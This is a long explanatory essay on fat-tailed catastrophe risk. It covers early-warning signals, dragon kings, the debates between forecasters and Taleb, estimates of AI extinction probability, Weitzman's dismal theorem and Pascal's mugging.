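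The story was believable because physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A fast neutron can break up a lithium-7 nucleus and produce tritium, a fusion fuel. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the size of this effect, and by July a new Los Alamos estimate was more than six times higher. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the real error lay elsewhere, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the cause may never be fully known. Whatever the cause, the designers underpredicted the yield by a factor of two. An error of that size would be harmless where theory leaves a margin of thousands, but not where the margin is as thin as in step 3 of the ignition calculation.

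Lithium-7 is a good example of a threshold. Neutrons with less than about 3 million electronvolts of energy produce no tritium from it, but at 14 million it yields about ten times as much as lithium-6 does. Physicists didn't recognise the reaction until they had ready access to neutrons above 5 million electronvolts. However many experiments they had run below the threshold, they would have found no tritium from lithium-7.

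### Early-warning signals

A lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then suddenly turn green with algae. Ecologists can't calculate this tipping point in advance, because theories of lakes and coral reefs aren't as good as the theory of nuclear reactions. But Scheffer and colleagues argued in 2009 that such systems often change their behaviour in detectable ways as they approach a tipping point.

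A stable system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance, but it returns more slowly near a tipping point. In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, when a new random disturbance is added. The variance is then 1/(1 − *a*²) times that of a single disturbance, so it grows from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 times that amount as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. The autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before, equals *a*. At *a* = 1 the system no longer recovers. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are therefore the two standard warning signals, and ecologists have tested them in laboratory populations, a whole lake and historical records.

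Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed a flaw in the historical tests. They simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size, and kept conditions constant so that nothing was pushing it towards a tipping point. Some populations collapsed anyway, through an unlucky run of deaths. In the 266 collapses they examined, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise beforehand than in identical populations that survived. A researcher who looked only at past collapses would count many of these rises as successful warnings.

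When the signal appeared, the population was still under a strong pull back to its normal size and would probably have recovered, so the fact that every one of those populations later collapsed doesn't make the warnings successful. The signal came from the start of the unlucky run itself. A different method, which fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point, made no false detections of a trend in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings don't claim that it is immune to the problem. They recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, which would be difficult to do for a planet or a civilization.

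Making an alarm more sensitive catches more real transitions but also produces more false alarms. The same two researchers measured this trade-off in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). When they set the variance test to catch 90% of simulated transitions, it gave a false alarm in 49% of the stable cases, even under favourable conditions. If one system in ten is really approaching a tipping point, only about one alarm in six would be genuine, and the test would miss a tenth of the real transitions. A collapse caused by a sudden outside shock may have no gradual approach to detect.

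### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, is more optimistic about prediction. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) argues that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, are too large for the power law that fits smaller ones because a mechanism of their own has amplified them. If all earthquakes instead follow one power law, a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop, and nothing distinguishes it at the start. Wheatley and colleagues applied the idea of dragon kings to the costliest nuclear accidents.

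The clearest physical case is a material under stress. Small cracks give off bursts of sound whose energies follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest earlier burst. An engineer who extrapolated from the burst energies would badly underestimate the break. Yet the bursts also accelerate as damage causes more damage, and Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry uses this pattern to test rocket pressure tanks.

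Sornette's financial example is about how people divide up the data. A one-day fall of 10% in the Nasdaq index happens about once in four years, or 1,000 trading days. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, but crashes of that size have occurred several times in recent decades. When he and a colleague treated each unbroken run of losses as one event, about 99% of the runs fitted a single curve, and the few largest lay far outside it.

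An experiment on rats gives better evidence that the mechanism changes, because the researchers controlled it with a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the connections between neurons. In nine rats on low doses, seizure energies followed a power law. In 19 rats on the highest tolerable doses, a power law still fitted many of the seizures, but there was also an excess of long ones of a characteristic size. The evidence from earthquakes is disputed. Some seismologists find more large earthquakes on particular faults than a power law predicts, while others find that the excess disappears when they stop dividing the region into separate faults.

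*Prediction* (2010) presents dragon kings as a direct refutation of the claim that black swans arrive without warning. But Taleb says that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. If so, the two ideas conflict less than they seem to, because a crash that Sornette's group expects can still be a black swan to everyone who isn't watching for it.

It is less clear how often the warnings are right. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette says that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese share prices. These may have been real successes, but calculating a success rate also requires counting the false alarms and misses. Wishful analysis could also lead people to find dragon kings after the event, since Sornette says no single method identifies them and analysts need a range of tools.

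### A model of sudden jumps in AI

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies similar mathematics to artificial intelligence. In his model, an AI system has a control quantity x (Perrier's α, which is not the tail exponent) that varies at random. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss while x is below a critical value c, but above c it jumps to a different state and the loss may be very large. He argues that the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses can have a fat tail.

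The second claim depends on how large the loss is just past c, and Perrier's proof assumes that it is unlimited right at the threshold. Suppose the loss equals (x − c)^(−m). It then exceeds y only if x lands less than y^(−1/m) above c. For large y this strip is narrow, so the chance of landing in it is proportional to its width, which gives a power law with a tail exponent of 1/m. If m is 2, the exponent is 0.5, about as fat as the tail for wars. But under this assumption, barely crossing the threshold is worse than going far beyond it, which would be strange for most dangers.

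In his own worked example, by contrast, crossing the threshold doesn't create a fat tail, so any fat tail in the losses has to come from x. The loss starts at zero and grows with the square root of x − c, so a loss above y requires x to exceed c by about y². If x has a thin tail, so do the losses, and if x has a tail exponent of 1, the losses have an exponent of 2.

The paper presents a mathematical model and contains no measurements of AI systems. Perrier acknowledges the lack of data on AI risk and leaves open what the control quantity x would be, suggesting computing power, training data, the system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it. He cites the scaling laws of deep learning in support of sudden jumps, but those laws describe errors that fall smoothly as models grow. Dangerous abilities might appear more abruptly, but his equations can't show whether they do. He recommends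 keeping x well below its critical value, but for AI nobody has yet identified x or shown that it has a critical value.

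## Can forecasters give useful probabilities for unprecedented catastrophes?

Governments can ask people how likely a disaster is even when the hazard has no record and nobody knows where its threshold lies. Some people are measurably good at forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran tournaments in which volunteers forecast political and economic events, and the most accurate became known as superforecasters. Taleb doubts that their skill helps with catastrophes, because tournament forecasters usually predict only whether something will happen, while the harm also depends on how large the event is.

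### Probability and expected loss

*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up, although he has bet on a fall. His forecast and his bet are consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, it will probably rise, but the average outcome is a fall of 2.3%.

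Disasters have the same gap between probability and average outcome. If losses have a Pareto tail with α above 1, the expected loss from events larger than a threshold K is

K × P(X > K) × α/(α − 1)

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance that an epidemic will kill more than a million people next year at 1%. Anna thinks the tail beyond that point has an exponent (α) of 3, and Ben thinks the exponent is 1.1.

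| | Anna (α = 3) | Ben (α = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of over 1 million deaths | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of over 10 million deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,260 |
| Chance of over 100 million deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16,000 |
| Expected deaths from epidemics above 1 million | 15,000 | 110,000 |

If a tournament asked only whether an epidemic would kill at least a million people, its scores could never distinguish Anna from Ben. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Anna and Ben would get the same score whether the epidemic killed two million people or 200 million.

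Asking about higher thresholds would reveal the disagreement. The expected loss above K equals K × P(X > K) plus the integral of P(X > x) over every x above K, so someone who gave a probability for every threshold would also have given an expected loss. Finding out who is right is harder, because the chance that a century will pass without an epidemic above 10 million deaths is 92% even if Ben is right, and 99.9% if Anna is.

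Taleb uses the same distinction against psychologists who report that people overestimate rare dangers. A person who gives the million-death epidemic a 2% chance, but imagines exactly a million deaths, expects a loss of 20,000 lives. If Ben is right, that person has doubled the probability but still expects less than a fifth of the true loss.

### The argument over COVID-19

In June 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians attacked the forecasts that had guided lockdowns and listed predictions that had missed badly (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*). New York had expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital when its intensive-care numbers first fell. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis included his own April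 estimate of fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season. By late June there were over 116,000.

The essay also accused Cirillo and Taleb of "astounding selection bias" for fitting their tail to 72 famous epidemics when millions of small outbreaks had gone unrecorded. Omitting small outbreaks doesn't distort the shape of the tail above a high threshold, as long as large ones are well recorded. But it does matter when assessing a new outbreak, because most outbreaks never get near the tail.

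Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, thought that both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken. If deaths have an α below 1, they have no mean for a forecast to aim at, so a single number describes the danger badly even if it happens to come true. Part of the reason is that epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose deaths multiply by e^r over an outbreak, and r is uncertain, with an exponential distribution that has a mean of 2. Then

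P(e^r > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−(ln x)/2) = x^(−1/2)

Thin-tailed uncertainty about growth has become a power law for deaths, with α = 0.5.

Taleb and colleagues responded to the concern about selection bias by saying that studying extremes is the purpose of extreme value theory, and that random subsets of 30 epidemics gave similar tails. Like their earlier tests, the subset test doesn't help if the record systematically omits large epidemics. Ioannidis and colleagues had pointed out that the list contains no epidemic originating in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV.

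The two sides also disagreed about how to judge a forecast after people have acted on it. Taleb and colleagues said that a warning can look wrong because it worked. That is true, but people can use the same argument to defend bad forecasts, since nobody can observe the epidemic that would have happened without the response. Judging a forecast too early is also a mistake. The June version of the Ioannidis essay listed as doubtful a prediction that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September, and the prediction proved correct.

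According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considers forecasts necessary but unreliable, whereas Taleb objects to basing any decision on a single-valued forecast.

Ioannidis and colleagues conceded that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed, that forecasters should give whole distributions, and that "better-safe-than-sorry" measures are legitimate until good data arrive. Taleb and colleagues conceded that some claims of risk are frivolous and that lockdowns can do lasting damage. Both favoured cheap measures such as masks. In practice, they disagreed mostly about long lockdowns, which Ioannidis compared to fire insurance that costs more than the house. He also asked how unlikely a worst case must be before a government may ignore it, and whether the limit is 0.1%, 0.001% or something far smaller.

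### Tetlock's reply

Taleb and colleagues had also called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure tails. American intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon be settled, and the organisers chose events that seemed to have between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

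Tetlock and colleagues see forecasting and precaution as complements. They roughly estimate that superforecasters who catch half of the events they watch for will raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of events raises those rates to 90% and 96%. Better forecasting allows fewer false alarms for the same share of events caught, while Taleb's argument concerns how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer disasters.

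Those figures are for fairly common events. Suppose a catastrophe had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and superforecasters were just as skilled at foreseeing it. At the threshold that catches half of events, only about 1 in 320 of their alarms would be genuine, compared with about 1 in 620 for ordinary forecasters. Superforecasters may also be less skilled at foreseeing events this rare. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how quickly this happens.

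They argue that Taleb needs probabilities too, because governments can't prepare fully for every threat and have to set priorities based partly on how likely each one seems. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues denied that the two approaches are complementary for fat-tailed quantities. They showed that a small error in a probability can produce a very large error in the estimated size of the event. For a power law, the size that has a probability P of being exceeded is proportional to P^(−1/α). Suppose a planner wants to prepare for the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, but the probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten. The planner's estimate of the toll is then wrong by a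 factor of about 2 if α is 3, but by a factor of 41 if α is 0.62, which is Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics.

They also asked for proof that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. It often wouldn't, though a rise from 1% to 10% might. Their reply leaves Tetlock's question about priorities mostly unanswered. Taleb's rule is to take precautions against fat-tailed, multiplicative processes that threaten a whole system. The data and the mechanism of contagion support putting epidemics in that class. For a hazard with no data, applying the rule still requires someone to estimate the probability that it belongs there.

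### The case against extinction probabilities

Human extinction caused by AI is the hardest case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

Forecasters can count similar past events, as car insurers do. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are weak evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Forecasters can also derive a probability from theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.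 Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI.

The remaining option is personal judgement, backed by a record of good forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants argued for months, with money offered for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

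Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring can't reveal who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it would take around a hundred million.

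These numbers are so large partly because F and G are forecasting different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So it is possible to detect whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general, but it takes many questions. This doesn't help us judge forecasts of extinction, because nobody could score them and extinction differs greatly from the events on any list of questions.

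The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages uncertain forecasters to report numbers near the top of their range, though they clarify in a note that it rewards reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%. That is also the right number for calculating an expected loss, for the same reason that model error raises very low estimates of accident risk.

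### Acting without a reliable number

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, from Tetlock, is that a policy implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observe that people debating national security often recommend policies without giving the chances of success. The implied probability is easy to calculate, because a policy that costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a loss L is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above C/(rL). In an invented example, a $10 billion policy would remove a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. Rejecting it because of its cost implies that the probability of the loss is below 0.1%.

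In this example, even a wide range of estimates can guide a decision. The two groups' medians in the 2022 tournament differ eightfold, but both are above the 0.1% break-even probability, so both would justify the $10 billion policy. If the policy cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability would be 10%, and both medians would be too low to justify it. The calculation still requires an estimate of how much risk the policy would remove, which may be as hard to know as the risk itself.

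Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They object to restricting AI development because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that goes beyond a contested guess. An implied probability doesn't provide one. But they also say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that someone who thinks the risk is unknowable can't be confident that restrictions would increase it.

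### How forecasts of AI have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, which people can score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-run questions from the tournament, on AI and other risks, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Their similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, though the two estimates were very different.

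The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters every month. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey about AI's role in developing better AI, which some experts believe will lead to an explosion of capabilities. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later survey, from April and May, and reports that over the previous nine months both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. This suggests that their earlier expectations were too low, although a revised forecast is weaker evidence of error than one scored against the outcome.

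It would be a mistake to conclude that their extinction estimates must be too low as well. The chance of extinction through loss of control can be split into steps:

P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(loss of control, given such AI) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Benchmark forecasts test only beliefs about the first step. Suppose one forecaster gives the three steps probabilities of 90%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 90%, 1% and 1%. They could predict every benchmark equally well and still differ a hundredfold on extinction, at 0.9% and 0.009%. If both had underestimated progress, they should raise the first probability, but this would increase their extinction estimates by at most a ninth. Faster progress might also leave less time to develop safeguards, which would raise the second probability, but benchmark scores don't measure that effect.

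Tetlock himself accepts much of this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe tournaments as poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute describes plans for a partial test in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. As questions about 2030 resolve, it will check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risks. If they do, their views will deserve more weight, but how much more depends on whether those questions tested anything beyond the pace of progress.

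## Do fat tails justify unlimited spending on precaution?

The larger a possible loss, the lower the probability at which a precaution breaks even. If the loss has no upper limit, that probability falls to zero, and any cost looks worth paying however unlikely the disaster is. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate change may come close to this case, and he called his result the dismal theorem.

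### The dismal theorem

Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption (goods and services) is worth C^(−η) to someone who already consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman usually takes η to be 2, so halving a person's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. As C approaches zero, the value of an extra unit grows without limit.

1. Set today's consumption at 1, and let Y be the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now. An extra unit will then be worth e^(−ηY), compared with 1 today.
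2. If Y follows a Gaussian with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the average worth of that extra unit is exp(−ημ + ½η²s²), which is finite.
3. In reality, people have to estimate s from n observations. They can never exclude a very large s. Its probability density falls only as a power, s^(−(n + k)), where k reflects what they knew beforehand.
4. Allowing for every possible s turns the Gaussian forecast of Y into one with a power-law tail.
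5. The worth in step 2 grows as exp(½η²s²), which outruns any power of s. Its average over all values of s is therefore infinite, however large n is.

On this reasoning, people should be willing to give up any amount today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. Ordinary discounting doesn't change this, because a fixed fraction of infinity is still infinite.

The tail doesn't need to be very fat for the theorem to hold. With 20 observations and k equal to 1, the tail exponent α for the logarithm of consumption is 20, compared with about 0.5 for the size of wars. But with more data, the product of probability and worth starts growing only at lower levels of consumption. If s is probably around 0.2, the product keeps shrinking with 20 observations until consumption is about 1/34,000 of its expected level, where nobody could be alive. With only three observations, it starts growing at about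 one-seventh. So the theorem matters in practice mainly where relevant evidence is scarce.

Weitzman thinks information is scarce about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, but didn't rule out much higher values. From the 22 studies behind that statement, Weitzman estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

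He then allowed for warming that releases more greenhouse gases from thawing soils and other natural stores. In a simple model, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks. Adding 0.067 to g, his estimate for this extra feedback, raises a sensitivity of 3°C to only 3.6°C, but raises 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and described them as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

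### Where to put the cap

Weitzman himself removes the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some disastrous minimum. He derives the minimum from λ, the rate at which people would trade consumption for a lower risk of destruction. For an individual, λ is about 100, so a person would give up roughly 1% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for the loss of civilization.

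When η is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. The largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of destruction is then

pλ/(1 + pλ)

| λ | Minimum consumption | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk | Worth paying to remove a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 83% |

A cap makes the answer finite but largely determines it, as with the infinite means fitted to epidemics. Removing a 0.5% risk is worth a third of all consumption if λ is 100 and nearly all of it if λ is 10,000, and no data set shows what λ should be.

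Weitzman says that even a willingness to pay close to 100% doesn't mean society should spend that much on the climate. The percentages in the table are the most society would pay for complete safety. A real policy might cost much less, or remove only part of the risk.

### Objections from economists

The theorem implies that the first guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value, but not that a society should spend an unlimited amount on precaution. Suppose a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having nothing in the future and will otherwise consume as much as it does today. If η is 2, the first unit it stores has infinite expected value because it might be all that anyone has. But each further unit is worth less, so the best amount to store is only about 6% of present consumption.

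Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts this point but doubts that it is enough to dismiss the theorem. Nobody can store consumption safely against a climate catastrophe, and cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. Suppose warming T has a tail exponent α, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The loss of utility (well-being) then grows as T^(γ(η − 1)), so its average is finite only if α is above γ(η − 1). A simple model of climate feedbacks gives α = 1, and a common assumption about damage gives γ = 2. If η = 2, the average loss is infinite unless policy raises α above 2.

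William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objects that the theorem requires special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) imagines planners deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Preparing for a once-in-a-century earthquake might require a distance of 100 metres. If preparing for ever rarer earthquakes adds less and less to that distance, the tail matters but a best policy still exists. Only a distance that keeps growing without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, would rule out a best policy.

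Nordhaus offers two kinds of evidence that climate change isn't like this. First, 400,000 years of ice-core data suggest that climate sensitivity is at most about 11°C. Second, he measured large falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and found a tail exponent of about 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. In his simplified model, the value of an extra unit is infinite only if η is at least as large as the tail exponent. If η is 2, the value is finite for both exponents, but if η is 3, it could be infinite for the exponent of 2.4.

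Neither kind of evidence settles the matter. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do. Millner points out that the usual damage formulas still leave people with something to consume at average temperatures that would boil their blood. The output figures come from single countries that others could trade with or send aid to, so they are weak evidence about a collapse everywhere at once. Nordhaus has a stronger argument when he criticises Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of 22 studies. If the studies are at least partly independent, combining them should narrow the range.

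The MIT economist Robert Pindyck instead disputes the assumption about utility. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he argues that an extra unit of consumption must be worth a great deal to someone near starvation, but not an infinite amount. He compares a thin-tailed (exponential) distribution for warming with a power law whose α is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4% under the power law. Consumption in his model is 1/(1 + T), where T is warming in °C, so 10°C of warming destroys 91% of it.

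The table uses his formulas with η = 2. It shows the average value of an extra unit of future consumption, relative to a unit consumed today, if that value stops rising once consumption falls to a given level.

| Worth stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of today's consumption (5°C) | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 9% (10°C) | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5% (20°C) | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 1% (99°C) | 13.0 | 62.6 |
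| No cap | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail justifies more precaution than the fat one because it makes moderate warming more likely. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is fat gives little guidance by itself. But the fourth row uses the minimum consumption implied by Weitzman's λ of 100, and the fat tail then makes an extra unit worth almost five times as much as the thin tail does. This formula reaches that minimum, 1% of consumption, at 99°C of warming, which no one expects. Bounding utility therefore removes the infinity, but the tail is still important.

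The main argument for a high cap is that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from existing. Pindyck accepts that the cap might be a large multiple of the usual value of a life for this reason. Millner says the standard models implicitly judge outcomes by average welfare, which ignores how many people exist. He prefers to add up how far each person's welfare exceeds a critical level, and finds that this gives catastrophes less weight. Counting every possible future life in full could give extinction far more weight, so the height of the cap is partly an ethical question.

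Another objection is that no society spends everything on a single risk. Nordhaus imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If utility has no lower bound, people should pay that no matter how small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. They obviously wouldn't, but they may be wrong to neglect some risks. Millner adds that a society's combined utility can be unbounded even when each member's is bounded, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

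A better argument against unlimited spending is that the budget is limited. Pindyck points out that if twelve possible catastrophes each seemed worth 10% of national income to prevent, preventing all of them would take 120%. We also can't rank the catastrophes if preventing each one has infinite value. When Weitzman explains why climate change worries him more than asteroids or genetically modified crops, he relies on ordinary judgements about how likely each disaster is.

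### Pascal's mugging

Nordhaus's asteroid resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2009. It is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies belief in God. In the puzzle, an unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to save 10^15 lives in return. If the passer-by gives the promise a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected number of lives saved is 1,000. If the passer-by lowers that probability, the stranger can promise to save more lives.

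Weitzman's formula has the same weakness, because only the product pλ matters. A 0.5% risk with a λ of 1,000 justifies giving up 83% of consumption, and so does a one in a billion risk with a λ of 5 billion. A society that followed this reasoning without limit would have to spend its money on whichever disaster somebody described as the largest. The climate case is less like Pascal's mugging, because the mechanism is known, Weitzman's probabilities are as high as 1% and 5%, and only the infinite result depends on extremely small ones.

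One response is to put an upper limit on utility, so that the stranger's promises eventually stop adding value. Millner cites the mathematician Karl Menger, who showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function allows some gamble with an infinite expected value. The drawback of a limit is indifference to scale near the top. Suppose the value of saving N lives is N/(N + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Someone with these values would rather save a trillion people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving any larger number.

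People could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This rule is simple and resembles what people do every day, but whether a danger falls below the threshold depends on how they divide up the risks. A danger with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year has about a 1 in 3.7 million chance each day, so a government that applied the threshold daily would never prepare for it. Weitzman also objects that a probability shouldn't be set to exactly zero just because it is small and uncertain.

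A more principled response is to assign lower probabilities to claims with higher stakes. If the chance that the stranger can save N lives falls at least as fast as 1/N, larger promises don't raise the expected number saved. One argument for this prior is that very few people can ever decide the fate of so many others. But such a prior can make true warnings almost impossible to believe. If 10^30 future lives depended on stopping an asteroid, an astronomer would start with odds of 10^30 to 1 against being able to save them, and a faulty telescope or calculation is far more likely than that.

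Choosing such a prior for the dismal theorem is also difficult. Millner mentions a method of representing ignorance that makes the prior probability of a large s fall exponentially instead of as a power of s. But in the Gaussian version of the theorem, the average is still infinite, because exp(½η²s²) grows faster than the prior falls. A prior that falls fast enough makes the average finite, but the result then depends on how fast it falls, which is hard to determine from observations.

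### Setting a budget

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars. The basic idea that a tail can matter more than the central estimate has some support. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a fuller climate model and found that estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tail. But discounting could still matter, which contradicts the stronger claim that tail risk overwhelms everything else. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, also accepts that tail events need careful analysis, but finds no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

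If the tail matters most, researchers should spend less effort refining the central estimate. Weitzman wants them to study the worst cases and fast ways to make them less likely, including artificially cooling the planet in an emergency. He describes his theorem as a generalized precautionary principle, but says he doesn't know how much extra caution it requires.

How much is worth spending depends heavily on what a policy achieves, even when the tail is the same. With λ at 1,000, completely removing a 0.5% risk of destruction is worth up to 83% of consumption, removing a tenth of the risk is worth at most 33%, and removing a thousandth is worth at most 0.5%. Pindyck adds that even without a fat tail, an affordable way of preventing a disaster is worth buying if the disaster would be bad enough and isn't too unlikely.

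## Would the fat-tail argument condemn every new technology?

Critics say that the fat-tail argument doesn't help a government that can't afford every precaution decide which dangers deserve one, because the argument applies to every new technology. No technology has a long record when it first appears, so somebody can always imagine a disaster that the record doesn't rule out and treat the missing data as a reason for alarm. Critics say this reasoning proves too much, because it would also have justified stopping railways, vaccines and computers.

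Critics add that most feared disasters never happened. In a 2023 debate on AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled warnings that the Church would lose control of its dogma because of the printing press and that train passengers couldn't breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. But his list includes only technologies that turned out to be safe and leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the early warnings were right.

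Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation. They accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They counted a case only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and scientists were later highly confident that it was harmless. The study is therefore better evidence about needless regulation than about unfounded fear. For example, it left out the scare linking the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine to autism, because nobody had regulated the vaccine.

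Even a better count of false alarms wouldn't be enough to dismiss a new warning. If 50 similar warnings of a civilization-ending disaster had all proved false, then by the rule of three, the chance that the next one was true could still be as high as 6%.

### Precaution has risks too

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

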